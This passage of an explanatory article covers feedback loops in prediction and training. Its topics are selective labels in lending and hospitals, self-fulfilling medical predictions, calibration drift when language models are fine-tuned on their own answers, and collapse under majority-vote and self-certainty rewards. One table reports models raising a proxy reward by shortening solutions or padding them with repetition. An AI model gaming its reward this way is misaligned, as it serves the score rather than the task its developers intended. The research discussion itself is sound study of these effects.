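where the sums run over the recorded cases and $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. In the forecaster's log, every success had a probability of 1 and every failure a probability of 0.2. Each of the 80 logged failures therefore stands for five, which restores the 400 failures and the true accuracy of 60%.

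A lender can make the same correction possible by approving a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise reject. Out of 1,000 such applicants, it lends to 50, so each borrower represents 20 applicants. If 45 repay, the lender estimates that 900 of the 1,000 would have repaid. The lender takes on some bad loans, and the estimate is rough, since one more default among the 50 would lower it by 20.

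*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proposes that this problem can arise in AI systems where a fast component decides which candidate interactions go ahead. If that component gives a useful candidate a low score and blocks it, the system never sees an outcome that could correct the score. As a remedy, the paper proposes letting through a random sample of blocked candidates at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on their scores.

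None of this works for cases that had no chance of entering the records. Their weight would be $1/0$, which is undefined, and there are no records to apply it to. Suppose a lender rejects 40% of applicants without exception and 90% of the rest repay. The repayment rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 54% if every rejected applicant would have defaulted to 94% if they all would have repaid. More loans to the approved group make the 90% figure more precise but cannot narrow this range. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates similar ranges for the average of the worst losses and ranks unseen cases by how much uncertainty their outcomes would remove relative to the cost of collecting them.

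Weights also fail when the analyst does not know what drove the selection. A judge may respond to a defendant's manner in court, which the file does not mention. Defendants with identical files then have different chances of release, and weights based on the file will be wrong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single estimate only if the file explains the selection and every kind of case had some chance of release. Otherwise, it gives a range for some measures of error.

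Disagreement between decision-makers can provide some of the missing evidence. If a bank assigns applicants to loan officers at random, a lenient officer will approve some people whom a strict officer would have refused. Whether those people repay is evidence about the strict officer's rejections. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences of this kind to evaluate algorithms. But this comparison isn't possible for applicants whom every officer would refuse. For such cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests learning from the experts' shared decisions, if there is reason to think that their agreement comes from expertise. A model trained this way will also learn any mistakes the experts share.

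### Predictions that change the outcome

A rejected applicant's ability to repay does not usually depend on the lender's forecast. Some forecasts do change what they predict, though, and the outcomes can then confirm a forecast that led to a bad decision. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt gave a mathematical account of this in 2020 under the name performative prediction. As the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which depends on the model itself. (This $\theta$ is unrelated to the signal reliability above.)

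*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital with a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. The hospital withholds the machine from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Over the next five years these patients don't get the machine, and they die. Engineers retrain the model on the new records, and its prediction falls to 0%. If the machines have improved in the meantime, the hospital can't tell whether they would now save some of these patients, because none of them are treated with one.

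Suppose that by then 40% of these patients would survive with the machine and none without it. If the survival forecast is 40%, the hospital treats them and 40% survive. If the forecast is 0%, the hospital withholds treatment and none survive. Each forecast matches the outcomes it brings about, a condition known as performative stability. But the mean squared error is 0.24 for the first forecast and zero for the second, so choosing the more accurate forecast would mean choosing the one under which every patient dies.

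Discrimination can mislead in the same way. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, then treats only the patients with the better prognosis, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, however, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most. With invented survival rates and equal numbers in each group, the results might be:

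| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival overall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

AUROC here measures how well the model ranks survivors above patients who died. It rises because the patients with the worse prognosis now do even worse. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

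A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. If the centre then retrains the model on the new data, the prediction drops to 20%, calibration recovers and the warning disappears. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, any changes it made to treatment had no effect on the outcome, so staying calibrated throughout is not a good sign either. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one.

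A helpful model can look less accurate after deployment. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond with fluids and drugs and the blood pressure holds, the warnings look like false alarms. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it even though it was helping patients.

These cases are hypothetical, but missing outcomes are common in real records. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, usually because doctors limited life support or because of another condition, such as organ failure. Earlier researchers often counted such patients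 as failures to recover. A model trained on those labels mostly learns to predict when doctors give up, and its pessimistic predictions could then encourage doctors to give up on similar patients.

Shen and colleagues doubt that weighting can be justified here, because the decision to stop treatment depends on the same prognosis the model is meant to provide, and perhaps on bedside observations the records omit. Instead, they used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued. Models with similar AUROC on the patients with known outcomes gave substantially different probabilities for the others. When the researchers trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes. The experts' estimates are still opinions, and doctors with the same training may share the pessimism that led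 to the original decisions.

Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend cluster-randomised trials for new models. Researchers randomly assign doctors or hospitals to use the model or work without it, then compare patient survival in the two groups. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would show 40% survival with the model and 50% without it, whatever happened to the AUROC.

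## Fine-tuning a model on its own answers

A lender or a hospital that retrains on filtered records still learns from events in the world. A model can also learn from its own answers alone. Engineers do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples.

### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

The practice is older than language models. In image classification, photographs are plentiful, but people have to label them by hand. Engineers therefore train a classifier on a few labelled images, let it predict the class of every unlabelled one, and treat those predictions, called pseudo-labels, as correct. They then continue training on both sets of images, replacing the old pseudo-labels with new predictions after each pass.

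If a classifier trained on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, mistakes a truck for a car, the next pass trains it to label that truck a car. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels "confirmation bias". It makes the network more confident in its mistakes and harder to correct.

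They tested pseudo-labelling on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The plain version had an error rate of 11.4% with 4,000 labelled images and 52.4% with 500. A network trained on 500 labelled images without pseudo-labels had an error rate of 43.6%, so the pseudo-labels probably did more harm than good, although the two 500-label runs differed in their training settings and test images. Certainty about misclassified images rose steeply during training, partly because the training included a term that pushed each prediction towards a single class.

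Two changes helped. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions, which discourages extreme predictions. The other change puts at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100, whereas random sampling would include about one. With 500 labels, mixup alone cut the error to 32.1%, the minimum of labelled images alone cut it to 35.1%, and both together cut it to 13.7%.

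### Why self-training need not sharpen anything

The model that gives the bridge's opening date as 1931 with probability 0.6 might give 1932 with probability 0.4. Training on an answer shifts the gap between the two scores toward that answer, in proportion to one minus the answer's probability. Training on 1931 moves the gap by 0.4 toward 1931, and training on 1932 moves it by 0.6 toward 1932. If the program always saves the model's most probable answer, every step favours 1931. If it draws answers at random from the model's own probabilities, the average step is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6, which is zero.

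The same holds for any model and any number of possible answers. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $p_\theta(y)$ for the probability of answer $y$. The average training step on the model's own samples is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

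The probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the parameters. Sumit and colleagues use this to show that sharpening is not inherent to self-training. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the same derivation in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*.

The argument covers only the average step, taken from the parameters that produced the samples. Real training uses a limited number of samples, and the optimiser adds noise. Suppose the model answers many questions like the one about the bridge ten times each, and training then sets its probabilities to the shares among those ten answers. The average probability of the preferred answers stays at 0.6, but the share is 0.7 on one question and 0.5 on another, and the next round starts from these new probabilities. Once all ten answers to a question agree, the other answer has a probability of zero and cannot return.

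Although no step shifts this model's probabilities in either direction on average, it eventually becomes certain about every question. It settles on its original preference in 60% of cases and on the alternative in 40%. If it was calibrated at the start, the preferred answers were right 60% of the time and the alternatives 40%. Its accuracy therefore falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, while its confidence rises to 100%.

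Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove a related result for gradient training. If the training steps average zero but vary, expected entropy falls, provided that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible step. A concave function curves downwards, so random movement lowers its average. For a two-option question where the only parameter is the gap between the two options' scores, this condition holds only while the top probability is below about 0.82. They also tried penalising every sampled answer instead of reinforcing it. The theorem predicts that entropy falls in this case too, through rare but large drops, and they observed such drops.

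### Five rounds on a small model

How much a real model sharpens has to be measured by experiment. Sumit and colleagues ran a five-round loop on trivia questions. In each round, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B wrote one short answer to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those answers for two passes. They ran the whole loop three times, with a different random seed each time. None of the test questions came from the training pool.

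The original model was so overconfident that its confidence had little room to rise. The researchers therefore calibrated it first with temperature scaling and used the same temperature for the later models. The final gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which they call calibration drift, was 0.049, with a standard deviation of 0.006 across seeds. Without the calibrated start, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by only 0.015, which would have been easy to miss.

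Overall accuracy and AUROC barely changed, but the most confident answers became less accurate. Of the 120 questions in the top fifth by confidence, the original model got 104 right, and the final models averaged 96. This decline does not depend on the choice of cutoff. Average precision, a measure of ranking that gives more weight to the most confident answers, also fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and the decrease was statistically significant in every seed.

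Sumit and colleagues had set out to test whether calibration degrades in an earlier round than accuracy. One seed supported this and two were inconclusive. They drew the distinction between a general rise in confidence and a worse ranking only after seeing the data, so it needs a new test.

### What caused the sharpening

The loop departed from exact sampling in two ways. First, it used top-p truncation, a common setting that makes a model's output less erratic. At each step, the sampler keeps the most likely tokens (words or pieces of words) until their probabilities add up to 0.95, and discards the rest. If the top token alone has a probability of at least 0.95, the sampler always picks it, and the model is then trained as if that token were certain. This happened at 73% of steps in the first round and at 90% after five rounds, because truncation discards more alternatives as the model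 concentrates its probability on fewer tokens.

Second, the researchers fitted each answer twice, which has an effect like counting one report twice. A single answer is a small sample of what the model might have said. If the earlier example had used one answer per question instead of ten, a model that matched it perfectly would have become certain after one round. The first pass moves the model part of the way towards the answer, so by the second pass the answer is no longer a fresh sample from the model, and the zero-gradient argument no longer applies.

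To separate the causes, the researchers tracked how much of the model's entropy on its own answers survived each round:

| Training | Entropy kept per round | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 79.5% | 3 |
| No truncation | 85.6% | 1 |
| A random half of the answers, fitted twice | 88.1% | 3 |
| All answers, fitted once | 94.4% | 3 |
| All answers, fitted once, no truncation | 100.3% | 1 |

With both departures from the derivation removed, entropy stayed flat, as the derivation predicts, but this result comes from a single seed. Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the sharpening to the second pass. However, a run that made two passes over half the data, and so took as many training steps as a single pass over all of it, achieved more than half of the single pass's improvement. Much of the benefit of a single pass therefore seems to come from taking fewer training steps.

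### When sharpening improves accuracy

Truncation harmed confidence in the trivia loop, but it can make a model better at programming. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, changing the temperature and truncating the output. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions without checking whether the code worked. The share of test problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Adjusting the original model's temperature at test time raised that share to at most 43.5%. The five other models they tried also improved after fine-tuning.

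Their explanation is that truncation removes a tail of wrong tokens at positions in the code where only one token is right, but leaves several continuations available where more than one could lead to a working program. The share of problems solved at least once in five attempts rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%, so the model did not simply repeat one solution. Correct samples were apparently not essential, since the model still reached 48.1% in a run where about 62% of the training outputs contained no code. These tests covered a single round and measured correctness, not calibration.

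In mathematics, a more confident style can reduce accuracy even when every training answer is correct. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct solutions. Training on solutions the model had produced unaided changed its score on a standard set of competition problems only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on solutions it had written with a correct solution in view lowered the score to 20.2%. Those solutions contained about 9 words such as "wait" and "maybe" per answer, compared with 183 in the unaided ones. Fine-tuning on them trained the model to reason as if a solution were in view even when none was. The loop was not fully closed, because the researchers selected for correctness.

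### Remedies

Sumit and colleagues compared several ways of limiting the drift. Truncated cross-entropy skips every token the model already gives more than 90% probability. An entropy bonus rewards spread-out predictions. Focal loss multiplies each token's contribution to training by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\gamma = 2$, a token at 0.5 keeps a quarter of its weight and a token at 0.9 keeps a hundredth. They also tried replacing half of each round's answers with the correct ones from the trivia collections.

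| Training, five rounds | Calibration drift | AUROC | Accuracy in the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
| Single pass | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 |
| Two untruncated answers per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 |
| Half correct answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 |

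None of the remedies reduced accuracy noticeably. The single pass, the entropy bonus and truncated cross-entropy kept the model close to calibrated, but their gains in AUROC were within noise. Focal loss and the second answer per question improved discrimination but made the model underconfident. Even these gains are tentative, because the researchers did not correct for making many comparisons, and focal loss was not significantly better than training on a random half of the answers, which gave an AUROC of 0.721.

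The correct answers had the largest effect on calibration, leaving the model's confidence 19 points below its accuracy. This looked like a clear success by the raw expected calibration error (ECE), because anything that makes a grossly overconfident model less confident lowers the ECE. Mixing in real data mainly helps prevent model collapse, and a model that avoids collapse can still be poorly calibrated.

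Selecting training data by the model's own confidence made the drift worse. When the researchers kept the more confident half of each round's answers, the drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. This result comes from a single seed, but its direction is expected, because the filter trains the model on the answers it was already most confident in.

### Recalibrating by matching entropy

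Most of the drift is a general change in confidence, so a new temperature can undo it. Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers, but Sumit and colleagues adapted a method that doesn't. After each round, they adjusted the temperature until the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated starting model.

With focal loss, entropy matching lowered the ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, and a temperature fitted on correct answers did only slightly better, at 0.091. For the version with half correct answers, entropy matching lowered the ECE from 0.192 to 0.074. It did not improve the standard loop, where the ECE was 0.090 with both the old and new temperatures and 0.089 with one fitted on correct answers. The evidence for entropy matching therefore comes mostly from remedies that had overcorrected and left the model underconfident. Combined with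 focal loss, it kept the better ranking and removed most of the underconfidence.

Entropy matching needs no labels during the loop, but it depends on labels used beforehand. The researchers had calibrated the starting model against known answers, and matching its entropy preserved that calibration. If the starting model had been overconfident, matching its entropy would have reproduced the overconfidence.

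Entropy matching also relies on accuracy staying roughly constant. Suppose the starting model is calibrated, with accuracy and mean confidence both at 57%, and a later model is only 45% accurate. Restoring the old entropy would bring confidence back to about 57%, which is now 12 points too high. It worked here because accuracy had hardly changed, and checking that requires labels.

### Models that revise their own answers

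*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 study in which two models repeatedly criticised and revised their answers, reports a stronger effect. Huang and colleagues compared plain prompts, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and fine-tuning, and concluded that overconfidence grew over the rounds. With prompting, high-confidence answers were less accurate in the fifth round than in the first. Sumit and colleagues found the same weakness in the most confident answers, using a different model and kind of loop.

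The overall conclusion obscures differences between the three methods. The two prompting methods return the model's criticism to it as text and leave its parameters unchanged. The fine-tuning used a self-correction dataset from other researchers, so it does not isolate the effect of training on a model's own answers. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 was more accurate and better calibrated than with plain prompts, while the reasoning model was worse on both measures. Step-by-step prompts tended to give lower ECE than plain ones, especially in Llama 2.

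Both studies found that a calibration done once at the start can become outdated. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, calibrating Llama 2 before the revisions left it with a higher ECE than not calibrating it at all. Their results and conclusion favour calibrating once, after the last revision, although the paper's abstract recommends calibrating in every round. Calibrating at the end is the more plausible recommendation, because it fits the temperature to the confidence values that users will see.

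### Larger models and longer loops

The models in both calibration studies had at most 8 billion parameters. Sumit and colleagues tested their remedies only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but they repeated the recalibration test at 8 billion, where the standard loop again gave an ECE of about 0.09 when they kept the old temperature. Their model wrote answers of at most 32 tokens with its reasoning mode off, and they measured confidence only on multiple-choice questions. A model that reasons at length can also change in other ways, such as by losing expressions of doubt, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

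Five rounds may also be too few to reveal a later decline. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyse a much simpler system, a linear regression with more features than training examples, which relearns from its own predictions on fresh inputs in each round. Early rounds remove noise that came from errors in the original labels. Every round also loses some of the signal. In their simplest case, the share of the signal that remains after $t$ rounds is

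$$\left(\frac{s}{s+\tau}\right)^{t+1},$$

where $s$ is the strength of the signal's direction in the data and $\tau$ is the ratio of features to examples, minus 1. At $s = 25$ and $\tau = 1$, the error inherited from noisy labels halves in each round, while 79% of the signal remains after five rounds and 44% after twenty. If the labels were noisy enough, the total error first falls and then rises. No such curve is known for language models, but it shows how a loop could look harmless, or even helpful, for several rounds before accuracy starts to fall.

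## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Fine-tuning trains a model to copy each saved answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. In mathematics, the scores usually come from an answer key, which is an outside check. Some researchers have instead computed the scores from the model's own outputs, which closes the feedback loop.

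### How the rewards work

With a majority-vote reward, the model solves each problem several times and the program takes the most frequent final answer as correct, even if fewer than half of the solutions reached it. A solution earns 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise. If five of eight solutions end in 12 and three end in other numbers, the average reward is 0.625. The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.375 for the five solutions and −0.625 for the three. Training then makes the five more likely and the three less likely. If all eight solutions agree, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

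A self-certainty reward needs no vote. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, scored each solution by how far the model's predictions were from a uniform guess, averaged over the solution's $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\bigl(V\,p_t(j)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary size and $p_t(j)$ is the probability the model gave to token $j$ at position $t$. If every token is equally likely, the score is zero. For a four-token vocabulary with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 2.08. Because the score covers the whole solution, it also works for tasks without a short final answer to compare.

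Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives its percentage scores on two mathematics tests and a programming test.

| Reward in training | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
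| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

The majority vote did about as well as the answer key. Self-certainty did slightly worse in mathematics but better in programming, which this training did not include. Some gains from this kind of training come from better writing rather than better mathematics. A smaller model in the same study at first produced repetitive text and solved 9% of the MATH-500 problems. Self-certainty training raised its score to 53%.

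### The odds of the majority answer

He and colleagues worked out what a majority-vote reward does to a single problem. Their analysis includes a common penalty for moving too far from the current model, with a weight of $\beta$. If the majority answer now has probability $p$, the best new probability $q$ maximises

$$q-\beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right].$$

The first term is the expected reward. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities have changed. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

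$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{\beta},$$

so the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

At $\beta=1$, each round multiplies the answer's odds by 2.72, which adds 1 to its log-odds. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer rises just as fast as a right one. An independent report from a source that is right 73% of the time would justify the same increase, but this sharpening involves no new observation.

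These figures assume that each round reaches its optimum. In practice, a round is usually one gradient step, which moves the probability only part of the way. He et al. prove that the probability still converges to 1 if the same answer wins every vote and every update moves that answer's probability at least some minimum fraction of the way to the round's optimum.

They checked both assumptions on four problems, drawing 1,024 solutions per vote. The winning answer never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. Their ordinary training used only eight solutions per vote, so a less probable answer was more likely to win by chance, whether the model's preferred answer was right or wrong. If a model gives 1931 a probability of 0.6 and 1932 a probability of 0.4, 1932 wins an eight-solution vote outright 17% of the time.

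The penalty does little to slow sharpening at the weights that engineers use. Zhao and colleagues used $\beta=0.005$, which makes the factor $e^{200}$, so the optimum of a single round is already near-certainty. Only the small size of each step keeps the model from reaching it right away. The default runs by He and colleagues had no penalty, and adding one with a weight of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

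### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose and then fell. To test whether poor settings caused the fall, the researchers varied four settings across five types of reward. The model eventually degraded under nearly every combination. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

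Training collapsed sooner when more solutions were included in each vote. With 32 solutions per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer completed a full pass without collapsing. A larger vote identifies the model's preferred answer more reliably, so training reinforces that answer faster.

In one extreme run, the researchers held a single vote on each of 1,024 problems and then updated the model 1,024 times using those fixed results. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on all three competition tests fell to zero.

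The type of reward affected how the model failed:

| Reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole solution | Solutions became too short |
| Low average entropy, or high average log-probability per token | Solutions filled up with repetition |

The probability of a whole solution is the product of its token probabilities, so rewarding a model for this probability favors shorter solutions. At 0.9 per token, a 10-token solution has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token solution has a probability of 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of being short, but a model can then raise its average by padding a solution with predictable phrases.

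He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using the average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the two that improved, the highest-scoring sample was usually correct even though the model's top answer was not. These runs didn't use majority voting, so they support the general idea of sharpening rather than the formula above.

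Training on one problem also changed the answers to others. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. In every case, two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. This is weak evidence, because the same two problems had improved under direct training and may have been easy to correct.

### Small sets of problems

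He and colleagues found that training collapsed within 600 steps on every set of 512 or more problems, but not on sets of 32 or 128. The pattern held when they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. They think a small set teaches the model isolated answers and leaves its general behaviour mostly unchanged. The KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32.

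The researchers then trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Agreement on the wrong answers rose during training, so the model became surer of its errors on these problems. Its scores on two competition tests still improved, which suggests that training on small sets does not harm its general ability.

This makes small sets suitable for test-time training, in which engineers train a model on the questions it has to answer, without using the correct answers. In one experiment, engineers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30 competition problems. After training, its single answers were right 68.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for its majority answer over 1,024 samples before training.

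That result is hard to reconcile with the convergence theorem. If the model had settled on its initial majority answer for each problem, its accuracy could not have passed 50.8%. Some information about the right answers must have come from the other problems.

### Why wrong votes can cancel

Wilson and colleagues suggest as an explanation that a language model uses the same parameters for all problems, and each training step adds up the contributions of a whole batch. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch of their main run, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and they estimate that the combined update still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of them.

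They compare the update from majority votes, $G_{\text{vote}}$, with the update that the correct answers would have given on the same solutions, $G_{\text{true}}$. Each is a list of changes to the parameters, which one can picture as an arrow. The first arrow splits into two parts,

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-s)\,G_{\text{true}}+E,$$

where $E$ is at right angles to $G_{\text{true}}$. The number $s$ is the shrinkage, the share of the correct step that the votes fail to deliver. Shrinkage acts much like a smaller step size, so it slows learning without turning it. The error $E$ is the misdirection. If $R$ is its length divided by the length of $G_{\text{true}}$, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

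$$\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2+R^2}}.$$

After 20 steps of training on votes, the 4-billion-parameter model had a shrinkage of 0.02 and a misdirection of 0.24. The cosine was 0.97, which corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees.

Misdirection depends on how the errors from different problems add up. Suppose a batch has $B$ problems, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them have a wrong majority, and the errors and the correct contributions have the same typical length. Let $\rho_E$ be the average cosine between the errors of two problems, and $\rho_G$ the average cosine between their correct contributions. Then

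$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_E}{1+(B-1)\rho_G}.$$

The factor $1+(k-1)\rho$ also determined how much correlated reports were worth, but here a shared correct direction lets the signal grow faster than the errors. The table is for a case where half of the majorities are wrong and $\rho_G$ is 0.02, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured on problems with a correct majority.

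| Problems in the batch | Misdirection if errors share no direction | Misdirection if errors are as aligned as the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 2,560 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The effect of unrelated errors shrinks as the batch grows, even though half of the votes are wrong, but aligned errors leave a floor of 0.5 at any batch size.

### Tests of the cancellation account

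Wilson and colleagues measured these updates at the start of training in five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Two updates from correct answers on different problems are themselves far from parallel, with cosines of 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each update is specific to its problems. The researchers therefore compared votes on one half of the problems with correct answers on the other half, then corrected for this noise. The resulting cosines were between 0.99 and 1.02, and the margin of error always included 1. (Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.)

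The comparison leaves out problems on which all of a model's solutions were right or all were wrong, because the answer key gives no update on them. For one model, this removed 92 of 256 problems. Votes can still update the model on these problems, including those it never solves. Adding them back left the corrected cosine near 1 but raised the misdirection within the batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

A separate test varied which rewards were wrong while keeping the number of wrong rewards fixed. On one set of solutions, the researchers reversed some of the rewards for correctness, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct.

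| Reward | Share of solutions with the wrong reward | Corrected cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversals | 20% | 1.01 |
| Reversals by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Reversals by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

Random reversals only shrink the expected update. At a rate of 20%, the update keeps 60% of its size, because the reversed fifth of the signal cancels another fifth. Reversals chosen by length push the update the same way on every problem, and at a rate of 31% the model moves away from the correct direction. This is strong evidence that the pattern of the errors matters more than their frequency, though the researchers imposed the pattern artificially.

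Even so, training on correct answers gave better results. On MATH-500, the majority answer over 64 samples was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after 20 steps of training on votes and 84.5% after 20 steps on correct answers. The accuracy of single answers rose far more, by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers. Training on votes therefore mostly made the model give its majority answer more consistently, as the sharpening account predicts.

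Training also corrected some errors. Of 66 hard test problems where the majority answer was wrong, 13 gained a correct majority, about three times the rate that repeated sampling alone would produce. But the gap between confidence and accuracy still widened. On the training problems, the share of solutions that agreed with the majority exceeded the share that were correct by 9 percentage points at first and by 15 later. When the reward was based on correct answers instead, this gap stayed at 9 to 10 points.

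### Reconciling the two accounts

The two accounts agree that, on a single problem, a vote returns the model's preference whether or not it is right. Batch size explains part of their disagreement about training as a whole. He and colleagues used batches of 64 problems. For the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal overtakes the problem-specific part at about 43 problems, so 64 is only slightly above that point. Their own batches of 256 were well above it, but increasing them to 512 did not close the gap with correct answers.

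The difference in duration matters more. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted 26 steps, whereas the most stable run in the other study took about 1,000 to collapse. Over nine steps, errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the correct updates. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but more slowly than the correct updates. This nine-step measurement doesn't rule out a later collapse or explain why one would happen.

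A plausible explanation is that errors become shared across problems as training goes on. Solutions that are too short or too repetitive earn a high reward on every problem, so these errors don't cancel within a batch. Under majority voting, a model could also earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Widespread misconceptions could do similar damage from the first training step. But neither group measured how aligned the errors were during a collapse, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

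Neither account easily explains the results from small training sets. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when a model revisits the same problems, yet the model that saw 32 problems 600 times did not collapse. GRPO may have prevented the collapse, because a problem stops contributing to the update once all its solutions agree. With only 32 problems, this soon happens to nearly all of them, whereas a large set keeps supplying problems on which the votes are still split.

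### Other subjects and other models

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and much of it from Qwen models. Rahman and colleagues tested majority-vote and self-certainty rewards on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, with 1,024 training problems in each run. Majority voting helped only a Qwen model with extra mathematical training, and only on mathematics and science. A general Qwen model improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Models trained with self-certainty rewards collapsed in every setting.

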